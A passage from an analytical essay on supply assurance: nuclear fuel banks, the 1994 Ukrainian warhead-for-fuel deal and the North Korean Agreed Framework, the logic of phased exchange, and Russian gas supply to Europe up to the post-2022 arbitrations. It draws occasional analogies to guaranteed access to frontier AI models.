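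The political conditions are harder to dismiss. One of the seemingly objective criteria depends on what the Board happens to be discussing, and the Board consists of governments. Harvey replies that a majority could reject a false accusation, which is some protection, but a country that needs fuel might lose months while the Board debates it. Developing countries did get the conditions relaxed. Britain first wanted buyers to accept the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but dropped this before the vote. Even so, eight countries, including Brazil, Argentina and South Africa, abstained when the Board approved the British scheme by 26 votes to none, according to AFP's *UN atomic watchdog approves nuclear fuel assurance proposal* (2011).

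Even if the fuel bank in Kazakhstan had existed in 1980, it would not have covered India, the best-known case of a political cutoff of nuclear fuel. India had no comprehensive safeguards agreement, which the bank requires. Once France was willing to sell it fuel, India would also have been ineligible because the bank is only a last resort.

John Ritch, who headed the nuclear industry's trade association, raised a related doubt when the bank was approved. He said nobody had explained to him how governments would refuse fuel to a country that was keeping its commitments and then supply it through the IAEA (World Nuclear News quotes him). The Kazakh bank partly answers this because the IAEA already owns the uranium, so no government has to agree to sell it. But Ritch was right that the situation would be unusual. The main enrichment companies belong to, or answer to, Russia, China, France, and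 a group made up of Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. These governments rarely agree on whom to punish. If they all refused to supply a country, the Board would probably also be discussing that country's safeguards.

The reserves also look small. GAO estimates that America's 96 large reactors need about 2,000 tonnes of low-enriched uranium a year, or roughly 21 tonnes each. The Kazakh bank would keep that fleet running for about sixteen days. All three stockpiles together hold about 400 tonnes, close to the amount American reactors were getting from Russia each year when Congress banned those imports in 2024. The American government handled that disruption by letting companies apply for waivers through 2027.

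For a newcomer with a single reactor, though, 90 tonnes is more than four years of fuel. The banks were designed for countries like that, and a much larger stock could disturb the market that other countries rely on. The size becomes a problem only if several countries lose their supply at once, as they might if Russia stopped exporting. The IAEA's published rules for withdrawals don't set out which country would be supplied first.

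### Did a bank persuade anyone to give up enrichment?

According to the Arms Control Association, NTI co-chairman Sam Nunn said in 2015 that the bank gives countries an alternative to building enrichment plants. The United Arab Emirates is the obvious test of this claim because it renounced enrichment and helped pay for the bank.

The dates don't support a large role for the bank. The Emirates announced their policy in April 2008 and made it legally binding in a 2009 agreement with the United States. At that point the bank had pledges of money but no approval, site or uranium. The agreement gave the Emirates American nuclear cooperation, which helped them order four Korean reactors that contain American technology. It also lets them ask for new terms if Washington gives a neighbour a better deal. In 2012 they signed fuel contracts with six companies, including Russian and French ones.

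Buying from several suppliers protects the Emirates better than the bank could. Their four reactors have a combined capacity of about 5,600 megawatts, and the bank's three reloads would refuel little more than half of that once. The Emirates also gave up less than it seems by renouncing enrichment, since they had no enrichment industry to close and four reactors are too few to justify building one. There is little reason to think they would have enriched uranium without the bank, though they may have found the prospect of it reassuring, and their $10 million contribution suggests they thought it worthwhile.

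Taiwan is a cleaner test because it isn't a member of the IAEA and so couldn't have used the bank. It still accepted a ban on enrichment in its 2014 agreement with the United States, on which it depended for much more than fuel. South Korea renounced enrichment in a 1992 declaration with North Korea, before any of today's banks existed.

South Korea has since moved the other way, obtaining American support in November 2025 for a process meant to lead to enrichment of its own. The Kazakh bank had by then been fully stocked for almost six years. Saudi Arabia told the United States in 2008 that it intended to rely on the international fuel market, but in January 2025 its energy minister said that the country would enrich uranium and sell it. Both countries could cite commercial reasons, and both have rivals with nuclear ambitions. A bank with a few years of fuel for one reactor does little to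 address either the commercial reasons or the rivalries.

The idea's supporters most wanted to influence Iran. It bought into a French-led enrichment plant, Eurodif, in the 1970s but never received any uranium from it, and Iranian officials have since cited this as proof that foreign promises are worthless. A bank under a neutral owner was supposed to answer that complaint, but Iran would have been ineligible because of its long safeguards dispute with the IAEA. Kazakhstan may also be useful as a custodian for Iran's own uranium stockpile, according to RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center*, which covered the negotiations between Iran and the United States in June 2026.

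Harvey predicted most of this. He expected the banks to reassure countries that wanted only electricity, and to have no effect on those that wanted enrichment for prestige or for the option of making a weapon. It is hard to check whether the banks reassured the first group, because governments don't announce why they never considered an enrichment plant. Most countries with nuclear power already bought their fuel abroad before the banks existed and still do. No government is known to have cited a bank as its reason for renouncing enrichment.

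The Kazakh bank has also received no requests for fuel since it opened, its operator says in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. It may still have been useful, because a reserve can discourage cutoffs by making them pointless. But it can do that only if a supplier is tempted to cut off a country in good standing. Russia, France and the other suppliers already know that such a country can turn to their competitors, so competition probably provides most of the deterrence.

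### Why uranium is easy to bank

Low-enriched uranium keeps almost indefinitely. The bank stores it as uranium hexafluoride, which is solid at room temperature, and the staff's main recurring task is to have the sixty steel cylinders recertified so that they remain legal to transport. The uranium is also compact enough for one warehouse to hold a few years of fuel for a large power station. Producing the same energy from coal would take millions of tonnes.

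The uranium is also interchangeable. The IAEA bought 32 cylinders from the French company Orano and 28 from Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom, and a customer would have no reason to prefer one to the other. The United States promises buyers from its reserve only that the uranium meets an industry standard. The reserve at Angarsk holds uranium at enrichment levels from 2% to 4.95%, according to World Nuclear News' *Go-ahead for nuclear fuel reserve*. This range helps it supply different reactors.

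But reactors can't use hexafluoride directly. A factory first has to convert it to uranium oxide, press the powder into pellets, load these into metal tubes and bundle the tubes into fuel assemblies. Each type of reactor needs its own assemblies, so a bank that stored finished ones would be useless to many of its members. Storing hexafluoride lets a single stock serve all of them, but it doesn't guarantee that they can get it made into fuel. India had its own plant for this work. A country new to nuclear power usually has to rely on a foreign factory, and the government there could block the export of the finished fuel.

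Some governments noticed this gap. In 2006 Japan proposed that countries tell the IAEA about their spare capacity at every stage from ore to finished fuel, so that the agency could match them with a country having trouble getting supplies. Harvey thought that covering every stage might also ease suspicion among developing countries, because the scheme would no longer be aimed only at enrichment. The British proposal says its model agreement could later cover fuel fabrication.

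Even a uranium reserve can become outdated if reactors change. Many of the advanced designs now under development need uranium enriched above 5%, which none of the three reserves holds. GAO reports that only Russia and China have the infrastructure to make it at scale. The existing banks would therefore not reduce the risk of a fuel cutoff for a country that bought such a reactor.

A reserve of anything else, whether gas or AI models, would therefore need a stock that stays useful in storage and works with many customers' equipment, or somebody would have to keep replacing it. The stock, and any facilities needed to make it usable, would have to be in place before a dispute began, in a country that the supplier could not pressure. The condition for releasing it should depend on facts that the supplier can neither dispute nor arrange, and the person who applies that condition should not answer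 to the supplier. Somebody would also have to pay to maintain the reserve through long periods when nobody used it.

The right size for a fuel bank depends on how long a customer needs to find another supplier. A bank with four years' supply for a large reactor would comfortably have covered India's wait for French fuel, but if no other supplier had been available, it would only have postponed the shutdown.

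## Ukraine and North Korea: nuclear capability exchanged for promised supplies

Ukraine and North Korea each agreed in 1994 to give up nuclear capability in exchange for promised supplies, whereas India gave up little of its nuclear programme to get fuel for Tarapur, and the fuel banks require their customers to give up nothing. Ukraine sent Russia the warheads it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and received reactor fuel, money and assurances about its security. North Korea froze the reactors that could make plutonium for bombs, in return for oil and a promise of two replacement reactors. Ukraine got its fuel, but Russia later invaded the country. North Korea got most of the oil but neither reactor, and the deal collapsed after the United States accused it of secretly working on another route to a bomb.

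### Could Ukraine have used the weapons?

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left about 1,900 strategic warheads in Ukraine, more than Britain, France and China had combined, along with 176 missiles and 44 bombers that could carry them to the United States. Most of what follows about who controlled these weapons comes from *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011), a history by a former American ambassador to Ukraine.

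American officials discovered only in the autumn of 1993 that Ukrainian troops guarded the storage bunkers and manned the launch posts. But both governments said a launch needed orders from Russian rocket-force headquarters as well as from the Ukrainian president. The Russians had also removed the firing devices from the warheads in the bunkers. Russian officials repeatedly warned that Ukraine was trying to acquire the power to launch alone. The Americans thought Ukraine might have the technical ability to do so but considered the warnings exaggerated.

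Soon after independence, the officers in charge of the missiles spent a day with Ukrainian officials working out what an independent nuclear force would involve. The warheads lasted 10 to 15 years at most, and many would expire by the end of the 1990s. Ukraine had no test site, and it would have needed its own supply of tritium, a gas that boosts the explosion and decays over time. All this would have cost billions of dollars, possibly tens of billions, while the economy was collapsing. Ukraine did have plenty of missile engineers, though, and one of its factories had built the newest missiles.

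In 1994, then, Ukraine could veto launches and could have built a deterrent, though it could hardly afford to. This was less than the finished arsenal it is often said to have given away, but it was still worth a lot to the United States and Russia. Washington wanted only one nuclear power to emerge from the Soviet Union. Russia had refused to bring START I, a treaty cutting both superpowers' arsenals, into force until Ukraine renounced nuclear weapons. Ukraine could block both the American goal and the treaty by keeping the warheads, whether or not it could fire them. Its government never published the officers' gloomy findings, perhaps because, as Pifer suggests, they would have weakened its bargaining position.

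### Warheads for fuel

By May 1992, Ukraine had already let Russia remove about 2,500 tactical warheads, the smaller weapons meant for the battlefield, without any agreement on payment. When Ukraine later asked to be compensated for the uranium in them, Russia refused.

Ukraine and Russia agreed to exchange strategic warheads for reactor fuel in stages. Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Its text, in the National Security Archive's *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994), provides for "simultaneous actions" on warheads and fuel. Within ten months, Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads, and Russia would send Ukraine fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, slightly more than the fuel bank in Kazakhstan holds today. The two countries would deliver the remaining warheads and fuel over the same period as each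 other. In a private letter, Kravchuk promised to finish the warhead transfers by 1 June 1996, a date he preferred to keep from his critics at home.

The amount of fuel depended on how much highly enriched uranium was in the warheads, minus Russia's costs for diluting it and making it into fuel. Officials put Ukraine's share at about $1 billion, according to the Deseret News' *3-Way Pact Sets Stage for Ukraine Disarmament*. The fuel came as finished assemblies that Ukrainian reactors could use directly, so Ukraine did not depend on a third country's factory.

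Russia's atomic ministry was nearly broke, and it still had to pay to make the fuel before it saw much benefit from the deal. The United States advanced it $60 million, to be deducted from what the United States would owe Russia for uranium under a separate contract. The advance cost the United States little because it was only an early payment, and it removed the one point at which Russia had to take a risk. The United States also promised Ukraine at least $175 million towards destroying the missiles, silos and bombers.

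In February the two countries agreed on monthly schedules. The first 60 warheads left in March. Ukraine complained that fuel deliveries were slow to start, but they had begun by April. Ukrainian experts watched Russia take the warheads apart, which settled the worry that Russia might redeploy them. Despite short delays and some complaints on both sides, the last two trains left Ukraine on 31 May 1996, one day before the deadline.

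Neither Russia nor Ukraine could gain much by cheating in any one month. If Russia had stopped sending fuel after the first ten months, Ukraine could have kept up to nine-tenths of its strategic warheads. Russia could have kept the remaining fuel if Ukraine had stopped the trains carrying warheads to Russia.

Ukraine was compensated for the tactical warheads it had already given up only because it still had strategic warheads to withhold. Yeltsin promised this compensation privately, in another letter, because he feared that other former Soviet republics would ask for the same. In February 1994 Russia agreed to cancel between $400 million and $520 million of Ukraine's debt, most of it for natural gas. In May 1996, a few weeks before Ukraine would have had no warheads left to withhold, a dispute over that debt nearly stopped the final shipments. The two governments settled it in time for the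 shipments to be completed.

### The Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine also wanted protection from Russia. On 5 December 1994, when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a country without nuclear weapons, the United States, Russia and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum. They promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders, and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless it attacked them in alliance with a nuclear power. If anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, the three countries would ask the United Nations Security Council to help.

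The American negotiators made sure that these promises had no enforcement behind them. When a Ukrainian minister proposed a treaty on security guarantees in July 1993, they refused and offered only commitments that the United States had already made elsewhere, in a form that the Senate would not have to ratify. They also insisted on the word "assurances", because America gave "guarantees" to its NATO allies. Ukrainian and Russian use one word for both, so the Americans stated for the negotiating record that the weaker English meaning applied.

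Ukraine obtained a clause under which the signatories would consult if a question arose about the commitments, but it made little use of the clause. Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes*, written for the Trilateral Statement's twentieth anniversary, called it curious that Kyiv had never invoked the memorandum, even when Russia imposed trade sanctions in 2013 to stop Ukraine from signing an agreement with the European Union. Those sanctions look like the economic coercion that Russia had promised to avoid.

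Russia annexed Crimea a few months later. Ukraine asked for consultations, but Russia did not attend. President Putin said that Ukraine's revolution had created a new state, with which Russia had signed no binding documents. In February 2022 Russia invaded the rest of the country. The United States and Britain kept to what they had signed, but this did not protect Ukraine because they had never promised to defend it.

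Russia delivered the fuel but broke the assurances partly because the fuel was cheap and Russia came to want Crimea very much. The timing of the exchange also mattered. Russia had to deliver the fuel while Ukraine still held warheads that Russia wanted. Its obligation to respect Ukraine's borders was permanent, but Ukraine handed over the last warheads in June 1996. By 2014 Russia had held everything Ukraine gave up for eighteen years, so a breach put none of it at risk. Monthly shipments could not have solved this problem, because the obligation to respect Ukraine's borders would have outlasted them.

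Ukraine may still have been right to sign, although one Ukrainian politician said that Kravchuk had "shamefully surrendered". Refusing would have left the country with an ageing arsenal, hostility from both Moscow and Washington, and no aid. In March 1994 the United States raised its planned assistance to $700 million, including the money for dismantling weapons. Ukraine would have had a deterrent in 2014 only if it could have afforded to build new warheads for two decades, because the ones it gave up would have been long past their service life.

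### A freeze for oil and reactors

North Korea had one small working reactor at Yongbyon, a partly built plant for separating plutonium from spent fuel, and two larger reactors under construction. In the Agreed Framework, signed with the United States on 21 October 1994, it promised to freeze all of these and eventually dismantle them. In return, the United States promised to arrange for two light-water reactors, the common type of power reactor and one less useful for making weapons material. The target date for the first was 2003. Until then, North Korea would get 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year (less in 1995) for heating and electricity.

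To pay for the promised supplies, the United States, South Korea and Japan set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) in March 1995. The European Union joined its board in 1997. A White House fact sheet, *KEDO, DPRK Conclude Supply Agreement for LWR Project* (1995), sets out who had to do what, and when.

| Stage | What North Korea would receive | What it had to do |
|---|---|---|
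| From the start | Fuel oil | Keep its reactors and related facilities frozen |
| Signing of the supply agreement, December 1995 | A contract for two reactors, repayable without interest over 20 years | Let the IAEA resume inspections of facilities outside the freeze |
| Completion of a "significant portion" of the project | Buildings and ordinary equipment | Comply fully with its safeguards agreement |
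| Arrival of key nuclear parts for the first reactor | The parts themselves | Send its spent fuel abroad |
| Completion of the first reactor | Electricity; the oil stops | Begin dismantling its old facilities |
| Completion of the second reactor | More electricity | Finish dismantling them |

This order limited each side's risk in the early years. North Korea kept its reactor and the plutonium in its spent fuel, while KEDO could withhold every sensitive nuclear part until inspectors were satisfied. But the agreement put off the hard steps for at least five years: dismantlement, the removal of the fuel rods and a special inspection of suspected nuclear waste sites (Congressional Research Service, 2001). That inspection might have shown how much plutonium North Korea had already made.

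### Late oil and unbuilt reactors

North Korea had received 1.9 million tons of oil by July 1999, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), but deliveries were usually late. In the first three full delivery years, KEDO met its October deadline only in 1996. It finished the 1997 deliveries in January 1998 and the 1998 deliveries in February 1999. North Korea received no oil in some months and 103,500 tons in October 1996.

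KEDO was short of money. The oil for the 1996 and 1997 delivery years cost about $132 million according to GAO, while contributions for those two years came to about $82 million according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). KEDO covered much of the gap with bank loans and supplier credit. The United States had promised to arrange the whole supply but contributed only $21–22 million a year, about a third of the cost. President Clinton had made the deal as an executive agreement, and Congress decided each year how much of it to fund. An earlier Congressional Research Service study, *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*, describes Congress as highly sceptical of the deal.

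North Korea asked for fixed delivery dates. In February 1999 it got its first provisional schedule, with a warning that the timing depended on money from several legislatures. North Korea also caused some of the delays, because its ports could not unload or store large cargoes quickly and it sometimes changed the destination at the last minute.

North Korea had a better way to complain than Ukraine did after 1996. When KEDO fell behind in 1998, with debts of $47 million, North Korea began maintenance work on its plutonium separation plant but did not restart anything, according to a U.S. Senate hearing. The American contribution more than doubled that year, to $46 million, and falling oil prices helped KEDO catch up. The maintenance work may not have caused the increase, but it gave Washington an early warning and was fairly easy for North Korea to do.

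The reactors were much further behind. Workers finished levelling the site only in August 2001, when KEDO had expected the reactors to be nearly complete. By the end of that year KEDO had spent $745 million, according to its *Annual Report* (2002), and work on the reactors had not gone beyond excavation. North Korea had withdrawn about half of its 185 workers in April 2000 in a dispute over pay, and KEDO brought in about 430 Uzbeks to replace them. KEDO poured the first foundations in August 2002.

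North Korea was also holding up the next stage. Nuclear Engineering International's *KEDO to be delayed* reports that inspectors expected to need at least three years to check North Korea's nuclear material before KEDO could ship the key parts. Unless North Korea began cooperating seriously at once, the parts would not arrive until after 2005. North Korea saw little reason to open its sites for a reactor that barely existed, but the reactor could not progress far until inspectors had access to those sites.

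### Who defaulted?

In October 2002, American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme for enriching uranium, which can provide material for a bomb without a reactor. On 14 November, KEDO's board suspended oil deliveries starting in December. After what the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Agree With U.S., Suspend Oil for N. Korea* (2002) called a protracted debate, it let a tanker already on its way deliver 47,000 tons. At the end of December, North Korea expelled the inspectors from Yongbyon. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it restarted the reactor. KEDO suspended work on the new reactors in December 2003 and abandoned them in May 2006. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon four months later.

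In a statement published by KEDO (2002), the board called the enrichment programme "a clear and serious violation" of the Agreed Framework and of three other commitments. The freeze covered only the reactors and related facilities, but North Korea had renounced enrichment in its 1992 declaration with South Korea, which the board cited. KEDO's founding agreement, reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (1995), also made the organisation's work conditional on North Korea acting consistently with the Framework.

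In a statement included in the Acronym Institute's *'Time to Decide Who Is to Blame for the Collapse'* (2002), North Korea's foreign ministry blamed the United States for the collapse of the Framework. It said that the oil clause was the only part anyone had observed, and that Washington had now broken that too. It also said that the Americans had delayed the reactors, placed North Korea in an "axis of evil", drawn up plans for a pre-emptive nuclear attack, and responded to its October offer of a non-aggression treaty by cutting off its oil. The ministry accused Washington of hiding behind KEDO, which had never signed the Framework. CBS News gave some support to this last charge when it reported that President Bush decided to stop the oil the night before KEDO's board met.

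*KEDO Suspends Oil Shipments to North Korea* (Kerr, 2002) treated the admission as fact in December 2002, but about a year later its publisher, the Arms Control Association, described it as a US claim. In 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant. This makes it very unlikely that the United States had made up the enrichment work entirely, though it doesn't establish how far that work had got by 2002.

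North Korea's default looks the more serious of the two. Its enrichment work was a secret attempt to keep what the deal was meant to remove, while the late oil and missing reactors were visible to everyone and partly North Korea's own responsibility. It is harder to say who defaulted first, because KEDO missed its first oil deadline in October 1997 but outsiders cannot date the start of the enrichment work precisely.

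The oil was supplied in exchange for the plutonium freeze, which was still working, and by 2002 it cost about $90 million a year. Even if the suppliers were entitled to stop the oil, doing so gave North Korea a reason, or an excuse, to resume the quicker route to a bomb.

### A surrender and a freeze

Once Russia had dismantled a warhead that Ukraine gave up, Ukraine could replace it only by building a nuclear weapons industry. North Korea, by contrast, could reverse its freeze, and it regained its leverage within weeks of losing the oil. It still had the reactor, the separation plant and the spent fuel, because the timetable had not yet required it to give up any of them. In 2003 it claimed to have extracted the plutonium from that fuel. If it had sent the fuel abroad in 1995, it would have had much less to threaten with when the oil stopped.

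The same arrangement made cheating less risky. North Korea could take the oil, pursue enrichment and expect to return to producing plutonium if caught. Losing the oil would also have been a small penalty. According to the Congressional Research Service, KEDO's oil made up about 2.5% of North Korea's energy supply in 2000 and fuelled about 8% of its electricity, though more in winter. China supplied far more energy than KEDO, and the government had already survived years of power cuts and a famine.

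Reversibility is only part of the explanation, because dismantling Yongbyon would not have stopped North Korea from hiding centrifuges, which enrich uranium, somewhere else. To prevent that, KEDO's members needed inspections of undeclared sites, which they had agreed to postpone. But without Yongbyon, North Korea would have had more to fear from getting caught, since it could not have responded to a cutoff of supplies by restarting a reactor.

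Even a freeze does permanent damage to a programme. North Korea left its two larger reactors untouched for eight years and never completed them. Such a pause would do more damage to an AI programme, because its engineers would find other jobs and its chips would age. A partner that offered to suspend its programme instead of closing it might therefore keep less leverage than it expected, and the supplier would still suspect it of continuing in secret.

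North Korea was promised more than Ukraine, even though its surrender was easier to reverse and so should have been worth less to the supplier. KEDO's *LWR Turnkey Contract* set a base price of $4.182 billion for North Korea's reactors, several times the value of Ukraine's fuel. But North Korea received only a building site and oil worth roughly $500 million, while Ukraine received about $1 billion in fuel, as well as debt relief and American aid.

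### Phased exchange and its last step

Both agreements relied on phased exchange, in which two parties who distrust each other split one large trade into many small ones. Each party can stop as soon as the other falls behind, so neither gains much from a single breach.

Suppose a buyer agrees to pay 8 for goods that are worth 12 to it, and the seller has to ship before the buyer pays. In a single exchange, the buyer could save 8 by keeping the goods without paying. If they split the deal into eight equal exchanges, the buyer pays 1 each time for goods worth 1.5. Cheating would save it 1 but lose it a profit of 0.5 on every later shipment, so it does better to pay when three or more shipments are still to come. This is the same condition for keeping a promise as before, except that fewer future exchanges remain at each step.

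On the eighth and last shipment, the buyer has no later profits to lose and so has no reason to pay. A seller who foresees this will not send that shipment. The seventh then becomes the last, and the buyer has no reason to pay for that one either. If both sides reason this way back to the first shipment, they never start trading.

Real exchanges often succeed despite this logic because the parties expect other dealings with each other, or because something secures the final step. Here a hostage worth 1 would be enough, compared with 8 for a single exchange. The parties could reduce the hostage further by making each step smaller than the last. The buyer will keep paying if no payment is more than a third of everything still outstanding. After eight payments of exactly a third, about 4% of the price would remain, which a hostage worth 0.3 could protect, so phasing makes the problem of trust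 much smaller but never removes it.

Ukraine sent off its last trainloads of warheads on time, even though it was about to lose its leverage, because it expected years of American aid and a place in Europe, and a quarrel over the last few warheads would have endangered both. What it most needed from the deal afterwards was for Russia to respect its borders, but it had no more shipments to withhold if Russia didn't. A promise of access to frontier AI would have the same weakness if a partner gave up all its leverage before it stopped needing the models. The partner could give up its leverage in stages over the first few years of access, but access in later years would depend on something other than that leverage.

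North Korea's exchange was harder to divide into small steps. Oil deliveries could be stopped and restarted one shipload at a time, but three-quarters of a reactor produces no electricity. North Korea's concessions also came in large steps, and they grew towards the end, when a safe schedule would have made them shrink. It would have had to open its sites in return for an unfinished building, then give up its spent fuel, and finally tear down its reactors.

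North Korea would still have depended on foreign suppliers after the second new reactor was finished. KEDO had promised the first load of fuel for each reactor, and after that only help in buying more on commercial terms. North Korea had no acknowledged way to enrich uranium. If everyone had kept to the timetable, it would have dismantled its own programme and then run its power stations on imported fuel, much as India ran Tarapur.

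## Russian gas in Europe

Moscow sold gas to Western Europe for more than half a century before it cut off most of its customers there in 2022. For most of that time neither side had to worry about a last shipment, because they signed new contracts years before the old ones ran out. The customers became dependent gradually, as they connected homes and factories to cheap gas and did not build other ways to import it.

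### Pipe for gas

Austria signed the first contract in 1968, and West Germany followed in February 1970. The Soviet Union had enormous gas fields but could not make enough wide steel pipe to reach distant customers. So the steelmakers Mannesmann and Thyssen agreed to supply 1.2 million tonnes of pipe, and banks led by Deutsche Bank lent Moscow 1.2 billion marks to pay for it. The utility Ruhrgas agreed to buy gas for twenty years, and Moscow would repay the banks out of its gas earnings. Gas deliveries began in October 1973.

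The Germans took the first risk, since they shipped pipe and lent money years before any gas arrived. Once the pipeline was built, the Soviet Union faced as much risk, because it owned a long line that reached only a handful of customers and it couldn't send the gas anywhere else. A pipeline is about as relationship-specific as an investment can be, whereas an oil tanker can sail to another buyer if the first refuses to pay.

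Ruhrgas could in theory have waited until the pipeline was built and then bought less gas than it had promised. Take-or-pay clauses guarded against this by making the buyer pay for a minimum volume each year, whether or not it took the gas. Suppose a contract covers 10 billion cubic metres a year with a minimum of 80%. A buyer that needs only 6 billion still pays for 8 billion, though it can usually collect the other 2 billion in a later year. The clause does not protect a buyer whose seller fails to deliver. That buyer has to buy gas elsewhere, prove what it cost and claim damages.

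The contracts linked the gas price to the price of oil products, and every few years either side could ask for a price review. If they couldn't agree, arbitrators set a new price. This was a sensible way to handle prices that nobody could set in advance, and tribunals ruled in favour of both buyers and sellers. In 2020 Gazprom, the Russian state company that had inherited the export business, repaid Poland about $1.5 billion after a tribunal cut the price. Another tribunal later raised Poland's price for 2018 onwards, which Offshore Technology reports could cost the Polish company Orlen $290 million.

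The contracts' exit terms were much weaker. *The Uniper-Gazprom Arbitration Ruling* (Stern, Yafimava and Ason, 2024) notes that the early German contracts had no termination clauses. Uniper, which took over the Ruhrgas contracts in 2016, had commitments to Gazprom that ran into the mid-2030s.

### Deliveries through the Cold War and after

The American government was the first to try to stop the trade. Western European companies had agreed to help build a new pipeline from Siberia, and President Reagan feared it would give Moscow money and influence. After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, he banned American firms from supplying equipment for the pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies using American licences. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their companies to honour their contracts anyway. Reagan lifted the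 sanctions that November, and the pipeline's gas arrived in 1984.

The Soviet Union kept supplying gas to Western Europe through the missile crisis of the early 1980s and its own collapse, apart from shortfalls that had more to do with cold weather and technical trouble than politics. It was less reliable with customers who could not hurt it. When Lithuania declared independence in 1990, Moscow cut off most of its gas and all of its oil.

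After 1991 most of the gas crossed Ukraine, which could interrupt Russia's exports just as Russia could interrupt Ukraine's supply. On 1 January 2006 Gazprom cut off Ukraine in a dispute over prices, and deliveries further west fell for about three days. A second dispute stopped all transit through Ukraine from 7 to 20 January 2009, cutting the European Union's gas imports by about 30%. Bulgaria and Slovakia had few other sources and suffered most. Russia and Ukraine each blamed the other.

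Russia responded by building a pipeline that bypassed Ukraine. Nord Stream, which runs under the Baltic Sea, began carrying gas directly to Germany in 2011. This removed one cause of interruptions, but it also let Russia put pressure on Ukraine without endangering its gas sales to Germany. In the early 1980s the West German government expected Soviet gas to provide about 30% of the country's supply. By 2021 Russia provided more than half of Germany's gas imports.

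### From pinching to cutoff

In the autumn of 2021 Gazprom delivered what its long-term contracts required but sold little extra gas, and it left its storage sites in the European Union unusually empty. The International Energy Agency calculated that these sites had a tenth of the EU's storage capacity but accounted for half of its storage deficit. They included Rehden, the largest in Germany, which Gazprom had acquired in 2015, a year after Russia annexed Crimea. According to Stern and colleagues, average monthly gas prices rose from €17–62 per megawatt-hour in the first eight months of 2021 to €82–111 in the last four. Strong demand in Asia also contributed to the rise. Gazprom's customers had no claim against it, because it had not broken their contracts.

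Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. In March President Putin ordered buyers in "unfriendly" countries to pay for gas in roubles through a special mechanism. Many Europeans saw the decree as an attempt to pressure them. Stern and colleagues add that it also kept future gas payments out of reach of European sanctions. Buyers in Poland, Bulgaria, Finland, the Netherlands and Denmark refused, and Gazprom stopped supplying them. Buyers in Germany, Italy, France, Austria and Hungary accepted.

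Germany accepted Russia's terms but still lost its gas supply through Nord Stream. On 14 June Gazprom said it would reduce the pipeline's flow from 167 million cubic metres a day to 100 million, and two days later the flow fell to 67 million. Gazprom blamed sanctions for interrupting repairs to a compressor station's turbines. In July it declared force majeure, claiming that events beyond its control excused it from delivering, and backdated the declaration to the day of the first cut. The flow stopped completely at the end of August. In September underwater explosions wrecked three of the four pipes that made up Nord Stream and the unused Nord Stream 2.

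The EU imported about 150 billion cubic metres of Russian gas in 2021, or 45% of its gas imports. In 2023 it imported 43 billion, or 15%, much of it liquefied gas delivered by ship. The share rose to 19% in 2024, but transit through Ukraine ended on 1 January 2025, and a year later the EU adopted a law to end the remaining imports by late 2027.

### What the tribunals awarded

Uniper bought about half its gas from Russia before the invasion, according to AP. After Gazprom stopped deliveries, Uniper still had to supply its customers, so it bought replacement gas at market prices. This cost an additional €13.2 billion in 2022, or about €66 million a day from the first cut to the end of the year. Germany nationalised the company that December to prevent its bankruptcy. The European Commission approved up to €34.5 billion of support, according to the Warsaw think tank OSW. Uniper eventually received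 €13.5 billion, according to DK Havenergi.

PE Media Network estimates that European companies have brought claims worth tens of billions of euros against Gazprom. The companies have won most of the known decisions, and Uniper's award is by far the largest.

| Claimant | Complaint | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gasum, Finland | Cutoff after it refused the rouble mechanism | November 2022: Gazprom had a valid excuse; Gasum owed it over €300 million, according to Gazprom |
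| Uniper, Germany | Gas not delivered from June 2022 | June 2024: over €13 billion, and the right to end its contracts |
| OMV, Austria | Gas not delivered under a German contract | November 2024: €230 million |
| CEZ, Czech Republic | Reduced deliveries in 2022 | February 2025: about €40 million, plus interest and costs |
| Naftogaz, Ukraine | Unpaid transit fees from May 2022 | June 2025: $1.37 billion |
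| NET4GAS, Czech Republic | Unpaid sums under contracts with Gazprom's export arm | May 2026: 96.46% of its claim, in its third case |

CEZ had ordered its gas before the invasion, and the tribunal upheld its claim in full. CIJ Europe's *Czech energy company ČEZ wins arbitration against Gazprom* (2025) gives the value in euros. Naftogaz won because Gazprom had itself signed a take-or-pay contract, as a customer for Ukrainian transit, and then stopped paying in full (Vara, *Naftogaz wins $1.3bn arbitration against Gazprom*, 2025). The figure for NET4GAS, a pipeline operator, comes from Transnational Dispute Management's *NET4GAS v Gazprom Export* (2026).

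Gasum's defeat is the most worrying of these decisions for anyone relying on a company's promise. The tribunal accepted Putin's rouble decree as force majeure even though the Russian state owns just over half of Gazprom, so a government could create the event that excused its own company. An AI lab that its government ordered to stop serving foreigners would have a better excuse than Gazprom, since the government would not own it.

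Uniper's tribunal evidently rejected force majeure for both the turbine and the explosions. Stern and colleagues find this surprising, because a blown-up pipeline looks like a clear case of force majeure. They suspect that Gazprom barely defended itself, since it doesn't seem to have appointed an arbitrator. If they are right, Uniper's victory is weak evidence of how a tribunal would rule against a supplier that contested the case.

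### How much anyone collected

Uniper has probably recovered about 4% of its award. Any damages go to the German government because it rescued the company, according to The Moscow Times (2024). Bloomberg's *Uniper Takes First Steps to Repay Germany for Bailout* (2024) reports that Uniper paid the government €530 million from funds set aside after the ruling. Uniper most likely already owed this money to Gazprom for earlier deliveries. Uniper paid the government another €2,551 million in March 2025, but that payment was part of settling the terms of its state aid and isn't evidence that Gazprom paid anything.

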